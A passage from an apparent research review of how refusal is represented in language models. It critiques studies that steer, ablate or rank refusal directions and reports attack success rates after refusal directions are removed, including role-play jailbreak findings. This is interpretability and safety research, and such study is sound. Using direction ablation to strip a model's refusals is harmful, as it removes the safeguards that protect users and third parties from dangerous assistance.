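*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) avoided this problem by putting harmful and benign requests into the same role-play framing. It studied Llama 3.1 8B and three other models without any extra safety training. When role-play overcame a refusal, the difference between harmful and benign requests remained strong at the words of the request but weakened where the answer begins. This supports the idea that framing affects refusal separately from the recognition of harm. Some parts of the framing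 also had much larger effects together than alone, which makes it less likely that each cue has its own fixed effect, as a list of one direction per cue might suggest. Reversing the internal effect of the scenario restored refusals, but it also made Llama and Gemma refuse more benign requests.

### How separate the secondary directions are

The decomposition always returns orthogonal directions, even when the underlying features are not orthogonal. Suppose training made a model respond equally strongly to two features with a cosine similarity of 0.6, one along (1, 0) and the other along (0.6, 0.8), and the two responses appear along separate directions. The decomposition would return (0.89, 0.45), which lies halfway between the features, and (−0.45, 0.89), which lies along the difference between them, so it would recover neither feature.

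The squared singular values would be 1.6 and 0.4, so the first direction would account for 80% of the total. Two equally important features would look like one dominant direction and one secondary one. This could be happening in Llama if harmful content and jailbreak framing overlap in its activations, as they did in the training data. The selective effect of the sixth direction shows that some of the ranked directions have distinct functions, which the ranking alone can't establish.

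Later papers sometimes cite the orthogonality itself as evidence. For example, *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists the discovery of multiple orthogonal safety directions among the findings that challenge the single-direction account. The number of directions that predict or change refusal is relevant to that dispute, but the method makes them orthogonal.

The evidence on prediction has a similar weakness, because at each layer Pan and colleagues searched the first 100 directions for the one that best predicted refusal. The selected direction had near-zero cosine similarity with the probe vector, yet it came closer to the probe vector's accuracy than the dominant direction did. Picking the best of 100 inflates the score, but the best of 100 classifiers guessing at random would score only about 54% on 1,000 evenly split prompts, which is roughly the size of the paper's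 test set.

The control is more informative. It used directions taken from the activations themselves instead of from the change in activations, and even the best of these failed to predict refusal. The paper labels this control as the base model, but its text attributes the activations to the trained model. In either case, the control suggests that the change in activations yields more predictive directions than the activations do. It doesn't show that the most predictive directions cause refusals, because in a data set where only harmful prompts contain jailbreak framing, a direction that tracked prompt length or style could also predict refusal well.

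Pan and colleagues conclude from these results that the probe vector combines several safety features. This is doubtful for the directions they selected, because a direction whose cosine with the probe vector is near zero contributes very little to it. By comparison, an equal mix of ten orthogonal directions has a cosine of 0.32 with each of them. A more likely explanation is that the prompts differ in many correlated ways, so quite different directions can sort them correctly.

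The paper also presents a theorem that every direction in the change contributes to the goal of training, but the proof fails. It relies on the claim that a fully trained model cannot contain a useless direction, because removing one would not affect performance. If performance stays the same, though, the original model was still optimal, so there is no contradiction. The top directions may well be useful, but the support for that comes from the experiments.

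Finally, the method captures only what fine-tuning changed. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss features the model already had, such as the ability to recognise toxic content. Since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct could already refuse before fine-tuning, some of the directions behind its ordinary refusals may not appear in the ranking. The direction that dominates what the model learned about jailbreaks may not be the one that mattered most to refusal before fine-tuning.

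Wang and colleagues found that one direction nearly suffices for safety refusals in the original Instruct model, which fits the finding that removing the dominant direction ended refusal. Their result is weaker evidence against the secondary directions, because the harmful requests they tested came from the test set of Arditi and colleagues and had no jailbreak framing. Directions that respond to role-play or hypothetical wording would therefore have had little effect.

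All the results about ranked directions come from Llama 3.1 8B. The group also trained Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B, but compared only how quickly they learned to resist the jailbreaks. It would help to repeat the analysis after fine-tuning on a task unrelated to safety, since that might also produce one large change and several small ones. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* gives some reason to expect this, because it argues that fine-tuning does not confine safety to subspaces of the weights that are separate from general learning. The paper studies weights rather than activations, so it does not refute the ranking in Llama, but it makes a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning more important.

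## Eleven kinds of refusal with distinct directions and one common effect

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, for example when a user asks for a translation of an attachment that isn't there. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues extracted a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The directions differ, but the paper argues that they all control refusal in the same way. Steering along any of them makes the model refuse more requests of every kind, and the choice of direction mainly affects the wording of the refusal. The claim that the directions share one effect holds up fairly well for steering but not for ablation.

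### How similar the directions are

Seven of the eleven kinds concern harmful or sensitive content, such as hate speech, help with crimes, or unqualified professional advice. The other four concern requests that a model can't sensibly fulfil, because they are incomplete, have no definite answer, need an ability the model lacks, or treat it as a person. For each kind, the group computed a difference-in-means direction, typically from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 ordinary ones.

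In Gemma, the 55 pairs of directions have cosine similarities from −0.06 to 0.92, with a median of 0.57. The average is 0.71 among the seven content directions and 0.64 among the other four, but only 0.42 between the two groups. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain these differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same kind of refusal have an average cosine of at least 0.97.

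A cosine of 0.5 is less remarkable here than it would be between two random vectors, because ten of the eleven directions use harmless prompts from the same pool. If the average activations for two kinds of refusal and for the harmless prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two directions that start from the harmless corner are then 60° apart, which gives a cosine of 0.5. Two kinds of refusal with nothing in common could therefore produce a cosine that is typical of this study.

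Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, provide better evidence of overlap. They compared refusals on safety grounds with refusals for lack of knowledge, using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. A set might include requests for the phone numbers of a real private person and a fictional one, plus a lightly edited version of each request that the model should answer. At the layer where the two refusal directions agreed most, their cosine was 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. Choosing that layer raises the figure somewhat, but it is still well above what a shared baseline would readily produce.

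### Steering at several strengths

Joad and colleagues tested steering on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. At the highest strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 98% of the harmful prompts and 88% of the harmless ones. In Llama, ten of the eleven directions raised both rates to at least 85%, while the direction for incomplete requests raised them to 65% and 70%.

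When a model refuses nearly everything, differences between directions disappear, so the lower strengths are more informative. The table shows the percentages of harmful and harmless prompts, in that order, that Gemma refused under four of the directions. Strengths are multiples of the lowest one tested.

| Direction | 1× | 3× | 6× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 |
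| Unsupported requests | 89 / 22 | 91 / 38 | 95 / 69 | 99 / 96 |
| Help with crimes | 95 / 22 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Unqualified advice | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

At three times the lowest strength, the advice direction made Gemma refuse 82% of harmless prompts, more than twice as many as the direction for incomplete requests. But the directions could still have the same effect, with some needing less strength to produce it. To check, we can compare settings with similar over-refusal. Where Gemma refused about 65% of harmless prompts, it refused 95% to 100% of harmful ones, whichever direction was used. That fits both the control-knob claim and the toy model of several inputs and one decision, where a direction that overlaps less with the sum needs a larger multiple to have the same effect.

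The test is weaker than it looks, though, because the refusal rate on harmful prompts was already 89% to 97% at the lowest strength tested. Any differences in how the directions raise that rate would show up at lower strengths.

Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 50% without steering to between 20% and 29% at the lowest strength for all eleven directions, although the paper describes both rates as rising. This is also puzzling because adding a refusal direction should not make a model refuse less. The 50% may reflect how the group selected the prompts rather than a fresh run without steering. The results for Llama at lower strengths don't help explain the drop, because the reported accuracies do not follow from the reported refusal rates.

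### Differences in wording

The directions differ more clearly in the reasons the models give for refusing. For each direction, the group steered the models on 25 harmful prompts that the models refuse even without steering, and a judge model labelled the reason in each response. Gemma cited its own limits in every refusal when steered with the direction for unsupported requests or the one for requests that treat the model as a person. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of responses treated the prompt as unclear. The seven content directions mostly produced safety or ethical reasons. In the paper's examples, the model answers a question about stealing money from an old lady by saying that it has no body, that it doesn't understand, or that stealing is wrong, depending on the direction.

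The pattern is less consistent in the other models. Under the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, Llama's most common reason for refusing was safety, at 48%. Under the direction for incomplete requests, 60% of Qwen's responses were not refusals, even though the unsteered model refused all of those prompts. This is a clear exception to the claim that every direction increases refusal.

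The group also rewrote the prompts behind some directions to invite a different kind of refusal on the same topic. When they turned harmful requests into requests beyond the model's abilities, the resulting direction raised the number of Gemma's refusals that cited inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites shifted refusals toward the intended kind by smaller amounts, and two had no such effect. The directions therefore reflect more than the topics of the prompts, though the evidence is uneven.

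Khindkar and Povarova measured the change in wording. They asked Gemma 2 9B questions about itself that it already declined, while adding a harmful-content direction. Words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same length gave at most 2.2. The model still refused more than 80% of the questions. The test had only ten questions, and the word list includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase is a switch from one stock phrase to another. In the reverse test, adding a direction for questions about the model raised the rate of phrases such as "language model" in refusals of harmful requests from 0.2 to 2.8 per 100 tokens.

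Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason, so a single decision could lead to differently worded refusals. The differences between their two directions became prominent only in the last layers, where one direction favoured words about availability and the other favoured words about law and privacy.

However, the two kinds of refusal differ before that point. A classifier trained on safety refusals also sorted 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, but one trained on knowledge refusals sorted only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, where guessing would get 50%. This gap appeared in the early layers, so some information about the reason for refusing seems to exist well before the model produces its words.

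### Ablation separates the directions

Joad and colleagues also ablated each direction and counted how many refusals turned into other responses, using more than 200 prompts from all eleven kinds. They compared the eleven directions with others computed from mixed sets of prompts. The table shows the percentage of refusals that each ablation removed.

| Direction | Qwen 1.8B | Qwen 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
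|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best mixed set | 86.3 | 87.1 | 81.1 | 69.5 |
| Best of the eleven | 76.6 | 91.8 | 14.1 | 39.8 |
| Median of the eleven | 25.4 | 6.5 | 1.3 | 19.5 |

The first row slightly overstates the typical result because it shows the best of about 16 attempts for each model. Even so, the contrast with steering is large. Steering with any of the eleven directions induced refusal in Gemma, but ablating ten of them removed at most 3.1% of refusals. These ten directions therefore don't mediate refusal and aren't evidence of a large refusal cone.

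The results seem to conflict with the paper's finding that ablating one safety direction nearly eliminates safety refusals. In Gemma, that ablation left refusal rates of 0% to 15% on the seven content kinds and 34% to 45% on the other four. Yet the direction from WildGuardMix, a general collection of safety prompts, removed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals in the larger comparison.

The two findings probably concern different directions. The group also had a curated set of 32 WildGuardMix prompts whose recorded responses were refusals. The direction from that set removed 95.7% of Gemma's content refusals, which closely matches the other finding, so "the safety direction" most likely refers to this one.

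But this undermines the paper's explanation that the mixed sets worked because their sources were diverse. The curated set came only from WildGuardMix, which also produced a direction that failed. In Qwen 7B, the direction from XSTest alone outperformed those from every mixed set. Which prompts are chosen seems to matter at least as much as how many sources they come from. Chance matters too, since directions from five random draws of one kind of mixed set removed between 17% and 64% of refusals in the same model.

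With results this unstable, a failed ablation is weak evidence that a kind of refusal has its own mechanism. The ablated direction could be roughly right but still miss too much of the signal. If refusal were a single signal along one direction, ablating a direction 45° away would leave half of the signal in place.

Ablating Gemma's best mixed direction removed 96.9% of content refusals but only 40.6% of the others, which suggests that the others depend partly on something else. However, some of them may not be refusals in the same sense. For example, a model can't translate a missing attachment, no matter how its activations are changed. The group's judge model also labelled as refusals some requests for clarification that human annotators disagreed about.

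### A shared core of features

To explain how different directions could have a common effect, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation x as a sum of learned features:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f measures how active that feature is. In the autoencoder that Khindkar and Povarova used for Gemma 2 9B, about 91 of some 16,000 features are active at a typical token.

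Two refusal directions can be different mixtures of the same features. If features d₁, d₂ and d₃ are orthogonal and of equal length, the directions d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + d₃ have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and steering along either one increases d₁. If d₁ controls refusal while d₂ and d₃ affect the wording, both directions would make the model refuse, but in different styles. Joad and colleagues propose a larger version of this, in which all kinds of refusal share a core set of features, and a larger set of features that affect style each appear in only a few kinds.

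To measure the core, they ranked features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. They took the top 1,000 for each kind of refusal and report that about 880 appear on all eleven lists. That figure is too high if their pairwise counts are correct, because some pairs of lists share only 731 to 787 features at the same layers. An earlier version of the paper reported a core of 421 to 591 features, which is consistent with those counts.

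Even the smaller core is far larger than chance would give, since two random lists of 1,000 would share about 61 features. But only about 91 features are active at a time, so many entries on a list of 1,000 may hardly ever be active on these prompts. Such features could appear on every list for reasons unrelated to refusal.

To test the idea more directly with steering, the group built a direction for each kind of refusal from ten of its top features. At the highest strength, these directions raised both refusal rates in Gemma to between 65% and 100%, while random features had much weaker effects. A few features are enough to reproduce much of the common effect in Gemma. In Llama, ten of the eleven feature directions made the model refuse harmless prompts more often than harmful ones, which fits less well with a core that represents refusal.

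The features' meanings are less certain than their effects. GPT-4 labelled the features by reading the prompts that activated them most, and its labels depended on the data. Its label for one feature was harmful public messages in the combined data and unsupported media in another set. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) warns that a plausible label may not describe what a feature causes, and therefore tests features by intervention before interpreting them.

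*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) shows why this order matters. In the model it studied, several features made up the refusal direction, but only one accounted for the direction's causal effect, by promoting "As" as the first word of the response. Similarly, only a few features in a core of several hundred could affect whether a model refuses.

### Over-refusal and the spread of variance

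Refusals of harmless requests, or over-refusals, may have a more complicated structure. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied harmless tasks applied to alarming text, such as classifying the sentiment of a violent sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, it took more principal components to cover 80% of the variance in the activations for over-refusals than for refusals of harmful requests, especially in the middle layers. They conclude that over-refusal occupies a higher-dimensional subspace, with directions that depend on the task.

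They also computed a refusal direction for each task and measured how much of each set of directions a single direction could cover. The gap was large only in Llama.

| Model | Over-refusal | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67.3% | 73.5% |

The spread of variance describes how activations differ from prompt to prompt, not how many directions control a behaviour. If activations have variances of 50, 30, 15 and 5 along four axes, two components cover 80%. But if refusal depends only on the fourth axis in later layers, ablating that axis would end refusals, even though it accounts for just 5% of the variance. Conversely, with variances of 90, 5 and 5, one component is enough to cover 80%, but a model with a separate refusal trigger on each axis would keep refusing until someone ablated all three.

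Trained networks show such mismatches. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) defines a feature's computational role as what the feature contributes to the output once the network has computed it, and distinguishes this role from the variance the feature explains. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network that used an easy feature and a hard feature for equivalent classification tasks. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one explained about 5%.

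Differences between tasks are an obvious source of extra variance in Maskey and colleagues' data. Activations in Llama's middle layers clustered by task, and over-refusals lay inside those clusters, close to the prompts that the model answered. The additional components may therefore reflect differences between tasks and texts rather than additional controls on refusal. The initial Llama data had only 48 over-refusals, all from sentiment analysis and translation, although the group later extended the study to twelve tasks.

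Ablation is a more direct test. When Maskey and colleagues ablated the direction for refusing harmful requests, those refusals fell from 65% to 20%, while over-refusals fell from 55% to 25%. They take the smaller drop as evidence that no single direction controls over-refusal. But they computed the direction from harmful requests, so the result doesn't show what ablating a direction computed from over-refusals would do. Joad and colleagues report almost no over-refusal after ablating the safety direction, but this doesn't settle the question either, because Gemma already answered the harmless prompts in that test before the ablation.

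*Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) computed a direction from harmless prompts that sound harmful, then made it orthogonal to the direction for refusing harmful requests. After ablation of this one direction, the model answered a substantially larger share of harmless requests. It answered only 3.1% of harmful requests, compared with 93% after ablation of the ordinary refusal direction. Ablating a single direction can therefore substantially reduce over-refusal, even if over-refusal activations spread over many components.

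Maskey and colleagues got a larger reduction with a method that adjusts its steering to the task. It eliminated over-refusals in their test, but refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 65% to 30%, so the method did not fully separate the two kinds of refusal.

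## A ranked subspace of refusal directions in Qwen 3 models

Researchers can also rank directions by how sharply a classifier of harmful prompts responds to them, regardless of how much variance they explain. Winninger did this for four Qwen 3 reasoning models and for Qwen 2.5 7B, an older model without written reasoning. In three of the Qwen 3 models, removing three directions suppressed more refusals than removing one. The work grew out of a forum post, *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models* (2025), which described a refusal subspace that can be reduced to one dimension in small models. Winninger concludes that larger models need several dimensions. The removal results fit this conclusion. However, adding the same directions mostly fails to cause refusals, and other studies have controlled refusal in two of these models with one direction.

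### Directions from a classifier's gradients

The method fits a classifier f to a model's activations at the last token of each prompt, with a target of 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. The classifier is a kernel machine, which scores an activation by its distance from each training example. Unlike a linear classifier, it can separate the two groups with a curved boundary.

At any activation x, the gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction in which the classifier's output rises fastest. The average gradient outer product combines the gradients at all the training activations into one matrix:

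M = average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

For a gradient (a, b), the outer product is a 2 × 2 matrix with a² and b² on its diagonal and ab in the other two places. If four activations have the gradients (2, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1), the averages of a², b² and ab are 4, 0.5 and 0. The eigenvectors of M, the directions it stretches without turning, are then (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their eigenvalues, the amounts of stretching, are 4 and 0.5. Each eigenvalue is the average squared slope of f along its direction, so this classifier responds mostly to the activation's first number and slightly to its second.

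The method then uses M to redefine distance, so that differences along the top directions count for more, and fits the classifier again. After several rounds, the top eigenvectors of M form the ranked subspace. Statisticians have used averages like M since 1989. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) traces the repeated version to a proposed link between these averages and the directions that trained neural networks emphasise. Winninger chose the method mainly for its speed, since it takes seconds on a laptop while the cone search takes hours.

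A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so its M would contain only one direction. The other directions in M come from curvature in the boundary between harmful and harmless activations. The boundary could curve because either of two inputs triggers refusal, or because the prompts differ in ways unrelated to refusal. Winninger used a mixture of English, French, Chinese and Japanese prompts, partly because linear classifiers separate English-only prompts almost perfectly. Some of the extra dimensions may therefore reflect how a model recognises harm in different languages.

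The classifier learned to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, not refusals from answers, although Winninger writes that the refusal decision varies fastest along the top eigenvectors. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, so a direction could rank high because it tracks harmfulness rather than refusal.

The starting point also restricts what the method can find. Winninger builds the first M from the direction of a linear classifier and a few axes along which the activations vary most. Winninger adds these axes because an M with one direction can never gain a second. Likewise, an M that starts with about a dozen directions can never gain another, so every direction in the final ranking is a mixture of the original dozen. For the linear version of the method, *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature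 Machines* shows that the first update fixes the subspace and later updates only reweight its directions. If refusal depends on a direction along which activations hardly vary, the method could easily miss it.

### How the subspace differs from a cone

Unlike the directions in a refusal cone, those in a ranked subspace don't each have to work on their own. They are included because a classifier responds to them, and the main experiment removes them together. The paper sometimes calls the result a refusal cone, but by this report's definitions it is a refusal subspace.

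The ranked directions are always orthogonal because they are eigenvectors of such a matrix. However, *SOM Directions are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues, 2025) found sets of useful refusal directions that are not orthogonal to each other.

"Removing five directions" also means removing the first fully and the other four only partially. To limit damage to the model's other abilities, Winninger scales the removal of each later direction by its eigenvalue relative to the first. With eigenvalues of 4 and 0.5, for example, the edit would remove all of the component along the first direction and an eighth of the component along the second.

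### Removing one, three and five directions

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from HarmBench that each model answered with harmful information. Cells with three figures show the results of removing one, three and five directions together.

| Model | No removal | Difference in means | Cone search | Ranked subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 65 | 67 / 72 / 72 | 77 / 75 / 96 |
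| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20 | 80 | 76 / 78 / 79 | 73 / 72 / 94 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2 | 51 | 52 / 56 / 56 | 52 / 83 / 92 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0 | 7 | 23 / 28 / 34 | 20 / 62 / 73 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0 | 6 | not run | 6 / 17 / 19 |

Qwen 3 8B provides the strongest evidence that refusal spans several dimensions. Removing the top direction raised the attack success rate (ASR) to 20%, while removing three raised it to 62% and removing five to 73%. With a baseline that computes a separate difference in means for each topic, ASR rose from 2% with one direction removed to 37% with five. The benefit of removing more directions from this model therefore doesn't depend on one extraction method, although its size does.

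The table's comparison with the cone search is not entirely fair. Winninger trained the cones with the models' reasoning switched off, because the search requires target texts that begin with an answer or a refusal, and Qwen 3's reasoning begins with "Okay" in either case. The cones were also trained on different prompts. They may have done worse on Qwen 3 8B because they were trained for replies without reasoning. Winninger lacked the computing power to run the search on the 14B model.

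The paper describes the ASR as rising monotonically with the number of directions, but in two models it did not rise from one direction to three. It then rose by about 20 points when the last two directions were added. These two rank lowest and lose the smallest share of their component, so they should have added the least to the ASR.

Wang and colleagues' measure of steering dimensionality gives no clear value for Qwen 3 8B, because the model's attack success rate (ASR) was still rising at five directions. The 14B model's ASR levels off after three directions, but at below 20%, which is too low to count as control of refusal.

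The effect of the top direction shrinks with model size across the Qwen 3 family, from 73% to 52%, 20% and 6%. Winninger suggests that larger models encode complex behaviours in subspaces with more dimensions. But size alone can't explain the trend, because one direction removed most refusals in Qwen 2.5 7B, which is nearly as large as Qwen 3 8B. Arditi and colleagues also found effective single directions in chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

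### Random directions as a control

Winninger also tried removing random directions, because the results would provide little evidence about the ranking if removing any direction weakened refusal. In Qwen 3 8B and 14B, the refusal rate stayed exactly the same with up to ten random directions removed.

In Qwen 3 1.7B, however, removing random directions raised the ASR from 22% to 45%. Removing the top-ranked direction raised it to 73%, and general disruption could account for a substantial part of that rise. The effect of random removal is surprising because a few random directions together contain well under 1% of an activation's squared length on average, and it seems that the small model's refusals are fragile.

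For the larger models, the random-direction control rules out the simplest objection, but it is easy to pass. A random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions usually captures very little of the difference between prompts, while the ranked directions come mostly from the axes along which activations vary most. Random mixtures of those axes would be a harder control. If removing three such mixtures also raised the ASR in Qwen 3 8B to around 60%, the ranking would matter less than the amount of information removed.

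### Removing and adding give different answers

Winninger tested whether the directions can also cause refusal by adding each of the top five to Qwen 3 8B's activations on harmless sentences. The first clearly induced refusal. The second did so for some sentences but soon turned the output into nonsense. The third and fourth had effects small enough to be noise, and the fifth never caused a refusal.

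The second to fifth directions therefore do not mediate refusal. Removing the first alone left about 80% of requests without a harmful answer, so even that direction mediates refusal only weakly in this model. Winninger says the asymmetry could come from an implementation mistake or a misunderstanding of the subspace's geometry.

Winninger also found that removing the lower-ranked directions without the first had much less effect. This may be partly due to the test's design, which left much of each component in place if the usual scaling applied. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the five directions are interchangeable.

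Three of the five directions had no clear effect when added, but adding a direction should cause a refusal if each one is a separate trigger. This makes separate triggers a less likely explanation for why removing several directions helps.

A single refusal direction that the method located imprecisely would fit better. Suppose refusal depends only on the component along a unit vector w, and that w has components of 0.8, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 along the five ranked directions. As with the edges of a cone, fully ablating one direction removes a share of the signal equal to the square of w's component along it, and ablating several removes the sum of their shares.

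| Directions removed | Share of the refusal signal removed |
|---|---|
| First | 64% |
| First three | 82% |
| All five | 100% |
| Second to fifth | 36% |

If refusal stops once 70% of the signal is gone, removing the first direction fails, removing three works, and removing the last four without the first fails. Adding the third direction would take 2.7 times the strength needed for the first, which could ruin the text before it caused a refusal. Only one direction matters in this example, yet it matches the pattern in Qwen 3 8B. Searching the five-dimensional subspace for the single direction that works best would help distinguish this case from one with several real dimensions.

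### Two readings of the 14B result

Removing five directions from Qwen 3 14B gave an attack success rate of only 19%. Refusal in this model may span more than five dimensions, or the method may have extracted poor directions. Winninger favours the first explanation for the larger models in general, because single directions failed whichever method produced them. But the methods shared some weaknesses. All the baselines on the 14B model used differences between average activations, and the ranked directions came from a classifier that did not use the model's responses.

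The best evidence for poor extraction comes from the same model. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, report that ablating one difference-in-means direction in Qwen 3 14B raised the ASR from 11% to 91%, and that adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. They used different harmful requests, and differences in judging may explain some of the gap between 91% and 6%, but hardly all of it. They also selected their direction by its effect on refusal, while Winninger selected layers by how accurately the classifier sorted prompts. The layer where harm is easiest to detect need not be the one where an edit most affects the response.

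If a single direction can do this, a subspace that contained most of it should have worked too, so the five ranked directions probably miss it. Removing them also lowered the 14B model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but not the 8B model's. Winninger had earlier suspected that rounding errors caused a similar drop, but the paper doesn't explain this one. In the 14B model, the edit probably removed the wrong information, since it harmed general knowledge and barely affected refusal.

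Similar doubts apply to Qwen 3 8B. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) contrasted prompts that the model consistently refused with prompts it consistently answered. They tested two single directions on 24 requests that the model normally refused. Ablating them gave average StrongREJECT scores of 0.60 and 0.50. These averages are not directly comparable with Winninger's figures, but they are far above the 7% for the difference in means.

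Yamaguchi and colleagues extracted two refusal directions from a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The directions scored 0.29 and 0.89, and they differed mainly in which part of the text the activations came from. A researcher who had only the weaker direction might have concluded that refusal in this model needed several dimensions.

The prompts could also have contributed. Winninger paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) found that such pairs gave almost useless refusal directions in Qwen 3.5 2B, though it used only ten test prompts. The pairing can't be the whole explanation, because the ranked method worked with the same pairs on the smaller Qwen 3 models.

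There is still some evidence for more dimensions. Yamaguchi and colleagues found single directions less reliable in their four reasoning models than in ordinary chat models, and ablation typically lowered scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%. The failure of single directions in GPT-OSS-20B is also consistent with more dimensions. One candidate that Reblitz-Richardson tested removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. However, Yamaguchi and colleagues reached average StrongREJECT scores of 0.52 and 0.56 on the same model with one direction at a time, and incoherent text is unlikely to explain scores this high.

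Whether a reasoning model refuses may also depend partly on the reasoning it generates after the end of the prompt, where Winninger measured its activations. Yamaguchi and colleagues generated several lines of reasoning for each prompt and several responses to each line. Refusal varied much less among responses that shared the same reasoning, so the reasoning affected the outcome, as Yang and colleagues also found. Directions from the end of the prompt may therefore be incomplete even if refusal is one-dimensional at each moment. Winninger leaves the question of how these subspaces change during reasoning to future work.

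For the 14B model, poor extraction is the more likely explanation, because a single direction from another study succeeded where five ranked directions failed. The explanation is less certain for the 8B model, because even the best single directions left many refusals in place.

### Doubts about measuring refusal

Winninger considers measurement the study's main problem. For example, a model might agree to explain how to build a bomb but give soap as the main ingredient. The model has not refused, but its answer is harmless, so someone has to decide how to grade it. Changing a judge model's instructions can also change the scores it gives.

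Simple methods work less well on reasoning models, because these models may generate a thousand tokens of reasoning before they refuse. Yang and colleagues labelled 50 responses from a reasoning model by hand and found that phrase matching detected only 36% of the refusals, while a judge model detected 84%.

Winninger used two judges, one strict and one lenient, and checked samples by hand. Neither judge was clearly better, and they agreed 84% of the time, so replacing one with the other could move an ASR by up to 16 points. The rise from 20% to 62% in Qwen 3 8B is too large to come from the choice of judge. The rise from 6% to 19% in the 14B model is small enough to come from it, but the narrow margins reported for those two rates, 1 and 4 points, suggest that the rise is real. Small differences between methods, such as the cone search's 3-point lead over the ranked subspace when each removes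 one direction from Qwen 3 8B, are harder to trust.

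## How refusal training sets the number of directions

The studies so far look for refusal directions in finished models and don't explain why refusal is so concentrated that one direction can control most of it. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traces the concentration to training data in which many refusals open with the same word. Training OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, on refusals with varied openings made refusal harder to remove with one direction. Developers may therefore have some control over how concentrated refusal is.

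### Why a shared first word aligns activations

A model picks its next word by comparing its last-layer activation with a vector for each word in its vocabulary. The larger the dot product, the more probable the word. When training teaches the model to open a response with a particular word, the gradient pushes the activation along

vector of the target word − average vector of the words the model now predicts

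The average weights each word by its predicted probability. If every refusal opens with "I", the first term is the same for prompts about weapons and fraud. If the model's predictions for the prompts are also similar, training pushes the activations on all harmful prompts the same way. Their differences from the average harmless activation then point in the same direction, and the mean of those differences is the difference-in-means direction.

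Training changes a model's activations indirectly, by updating its weights, so the gradient is only a guide to how the activations will move. Labunets therefore also measured the movement directly by taking one tiny training step for each prompt, recording how the activation changed, and restoring the weights.

### Stable rank and the first-word lemma

To measure how well a set of vectors lines up, Labunets stacks them as the rows of a matrix and computes its stable rank from the singular values:

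stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. For singular values of 6, 3, 2 and 1, it is 50/36, or about 1.4. It is 1 when all the rows lie along one direction. Unlike the effective rank in the study of Llama 3.1 8B, it doesn't require a threshold.

A lemma in the paper gives the stable rank of the first words themselves. Take a table with one row per refusal and one column per word in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of the word that opens the refusal and 0 everywhere else. The stable rank of this table is

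1 / (share of refusals that open with the commonest first word)

Each refusal has only one first word, so the columns are orthogonal, and each squared singular value is the number of refusals that begin with a particular word. The squared values sum to the total number of refusals, and the largest is the count for the most common first word.

| First words of 60 refusals | Count of the commonest | Stable rank |
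|---|---|---|
| All alike | 60 | 1 |
| Half alike | 30 | 2 |
| Five equally common openings | 12 | 5 |

In the second row, the stable rank would still be 2 even if the other 30 refusals opened with 30 different words. Adding a few rare openings to a data set therefore raises the stable rank only slightly. To raise it substantially, the different openings have to occur roughly equally often.

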